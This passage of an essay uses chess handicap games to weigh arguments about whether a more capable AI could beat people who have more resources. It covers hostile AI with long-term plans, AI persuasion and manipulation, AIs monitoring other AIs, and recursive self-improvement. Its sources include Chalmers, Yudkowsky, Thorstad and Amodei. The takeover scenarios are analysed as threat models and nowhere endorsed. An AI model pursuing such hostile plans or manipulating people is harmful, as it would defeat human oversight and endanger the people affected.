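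An agent also doesn't always have to predict what it can control. One of titotal's readers suggested that controlling the planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it a year ahead. Barak and Edelman also doubt that superior intelligence helps much with manipulation, which they compare to persuading a dog to give up a bone. The experiments described earlier, in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters, count against that comparison, though none involved asking people to do anything seriously harmful to themselves.

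### People with AI of their own

Barak and Edelman's other main point is that people would have AI systems on their side to write software, search for security flaws and monitor other AIs. The contest would then be between a hostile AI with long-term plans and people who use AIs with narrower tasks.

Barak and Edelman note that in chess, teams of a person and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. But they know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because engines had become so strong that the person had nothing to add. Once the person adds nothing, the result depends on which side has the better engine and more computing power.

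The engine tests help quantify this version of titotal's suggestion. Stockfish 14 matched a version about three years newer when it had roughly 6 to 16 times as much thinking time, depending on the speed of the game. So a weaker system with more computation can match a stronger one, at least across a gap of that size. The tests don't show whether people could trust their own system, which is the harder problem outside chess.

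People also might not have more resources than AI. One reader thought companies might find it easier to give AI money and machines than intelligence, and asked what would happen if Stockfish had three extra queens. Another said that computer opponents in strategy games often receive extra resources at the highest difficulty and still lose to good human players. Those opponents use their resources poorly, much like a child with an extra knight.

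### Which differences a game could measure

Only some of these differences are easy to build into a game. Readers suggested StarCraft as a better test than chess. It is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources and can't see the whole map.

| Difference from chess | Side it usually favours | What a handicap game could test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | more capable | Its effect in poker, or in strategy games with a hidden map |
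| Resources that players can acquire | more capable | Whether a small economy can overtake a large one |
| Acting without waiting for a turn | more capable | The value of speed in real-time games |
| Shifting alliances | more capable | Bargaining between several players, but only over what the game contains |
| New technology | more capable | Very little, because the designers decide what players can invent |
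| Help from other AIs | weaker | The result when the weaker player can use an engine |
| Slow experiments | weaker | The effect of a delay, but not how long real experiments would take |
| Physical limits | weaker | Only the limits that the rules impose |
| Early detection | weaker | The value of a head start, but not the chance of getting one |

A game with all these features would still show only how much skill makes up for a given shortage of resources in that game. Even within chess, that amount changes with the players and the pieces, and nobody has a way to convert knights or bishops into armies or power stations. Handicap games can show which features raise or lower the value of a head start, and by how much within the game.

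### Building better systems

The argument so far has been about who wins when each side's ability is fixed. Other arguments are about whether more intelligent systems can build still more intelligent ones. Chess engines don't do this, which is why one of titotal's readers thought them a poor model of an AGI. An AI that improves itself during a conflict could win despite a handicap that would have been large enough to defeat it at the start. In the interview with Shapira, Miles's account of how things could go wrong begins with AIs doing AI research with less and less human supervision.

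The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). If people create a system somewhat more intelligent than themselves, it should be better than they are at designing such systems, so it can create a still more intelligent one, and so on. The argument depends on the claim that increases in intelligence, or in certain kinds of it, always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis.

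Chalmers discusses several ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or it may not correlate with skill in design. Returns may also diminish, with a 10% increase in one generation followed by 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The total increase would then level off at about 21%, whereas at a steady 10% per generation, intelligence would increase more than tenfold in 25 generations. Chalmers doubts that returns would start to diminish just above the human level, since even small differences in ability between people can lead to large differences in what they design.

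Handicap results don't bear on Chalmers's proportionality thesis. A version of Leela that can give a larger handicap is better at beating people but no better at designing engines. The Elo scale also can't express a 10% increase in intelligence, because it has no natural zero. Even if the fair handicap turned out to be exactly proportional to the rating gap, that wouldn't be the kind of proportionality Chalmers needs.

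Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, asked a similar question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The key quantity, which he calls "returns on cognitive reinvestment", is how much further improvement a system gets by using its thinking to develop better minds or faster computers. He compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each unit of improvement leads to k further units. If k is 0.5, one initial unit grows to two in total and then stops. If k is 0.9, it grows to ten. If k stays at 1 or above, the growth doesn't stop.

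Yudkowsky's evidence includes human evolution, in which he sees no sign that each gain in intelligence needed far more natural selection than the last. He also considers the progress of chess programs, so games do bear on his question a little. The experiments with extra computation measure how much strength an engine gains from it. In Hex the gain per doubling was steady until play was perfect, and in chess it shrank. But none of these engines used its strength at the game to design a better engine, so the experiments don't show whether such gains would lead to further gains.

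Later critics have focused on diminishing returns. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that good ideas become harder to find as research advances. He cites an estimate that continuing to double the number of transistors on a chip at the regular pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If that pattern holds for AI, some of the gain from better AI researchers would only keep progress from slowing. Handicap games provide no evidence about this, because the rules of chess don't get harder as players improve.

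Barak and Edelman make the narrower point that if an AI's performance depends mainly on computation and data, rewriting its own software will bring only limited gains, and further improvement will require more hardware. The engine tests partly contradict this. Stockfish 17 was well ahead of Stockfish 14 when both had equal time, so better software and networks were worth as much as a large increase in computing time. The tests don't show how long such gains could continue.

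### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes an approach closer to that of the handicap games. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he borrows from economics the idea that adding more of one input helps less when another is scarce. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and extra pilots don't help if it has no planes. He proposes to ask the same about intelligence, which he calls its "marginal returns", and to look for the other factors that hold progress back when intelligence is plentiful. He lists five:

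- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a certain rate, so biological experiments take time.
- Some questions need data that nobody has, as in particle physics.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead, even for a very capable AI.
- Laws, habits and people's unwillingness to change can stop a technology that works.
- Physical laws set limits that no intelligence can remove, such as the speed of light.

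Handicap evidence bears indirectly on a few of these factors. Even a perfect Go player can give away only so much, which is a small example of a ceiling that more skill can't raise, and the forecasting results show how chance can hide a difference in ability. The other factors hardly appear in board games. A chess engine never has to persuade a regulator or wait for a cell to divide, and it can play a million practice games whenever its developers want more data.

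Amodei also expects most of these limits to loosen over time. An AI that can't speed up an experiment may find a way to learn more from each one, or develop methods that need fewer. The handicap in an odds game doesn't loosen in this way. A player who starts without a queen can get one only by moving a pawn to the far side of the board. Amodei forecasts that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, roughly ten times the usual pace.

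His essay is mostly about problems such as disease and poverty, so it doesn't answer the question that divides Miles and titotal. The odds bots' main advantage would also be of little use on such problems. Leela overcame a missing queen by steering people into positions where they were likely to go wrong, but an AI trying to speed up a chemistry experiment has no opponent to mislead.
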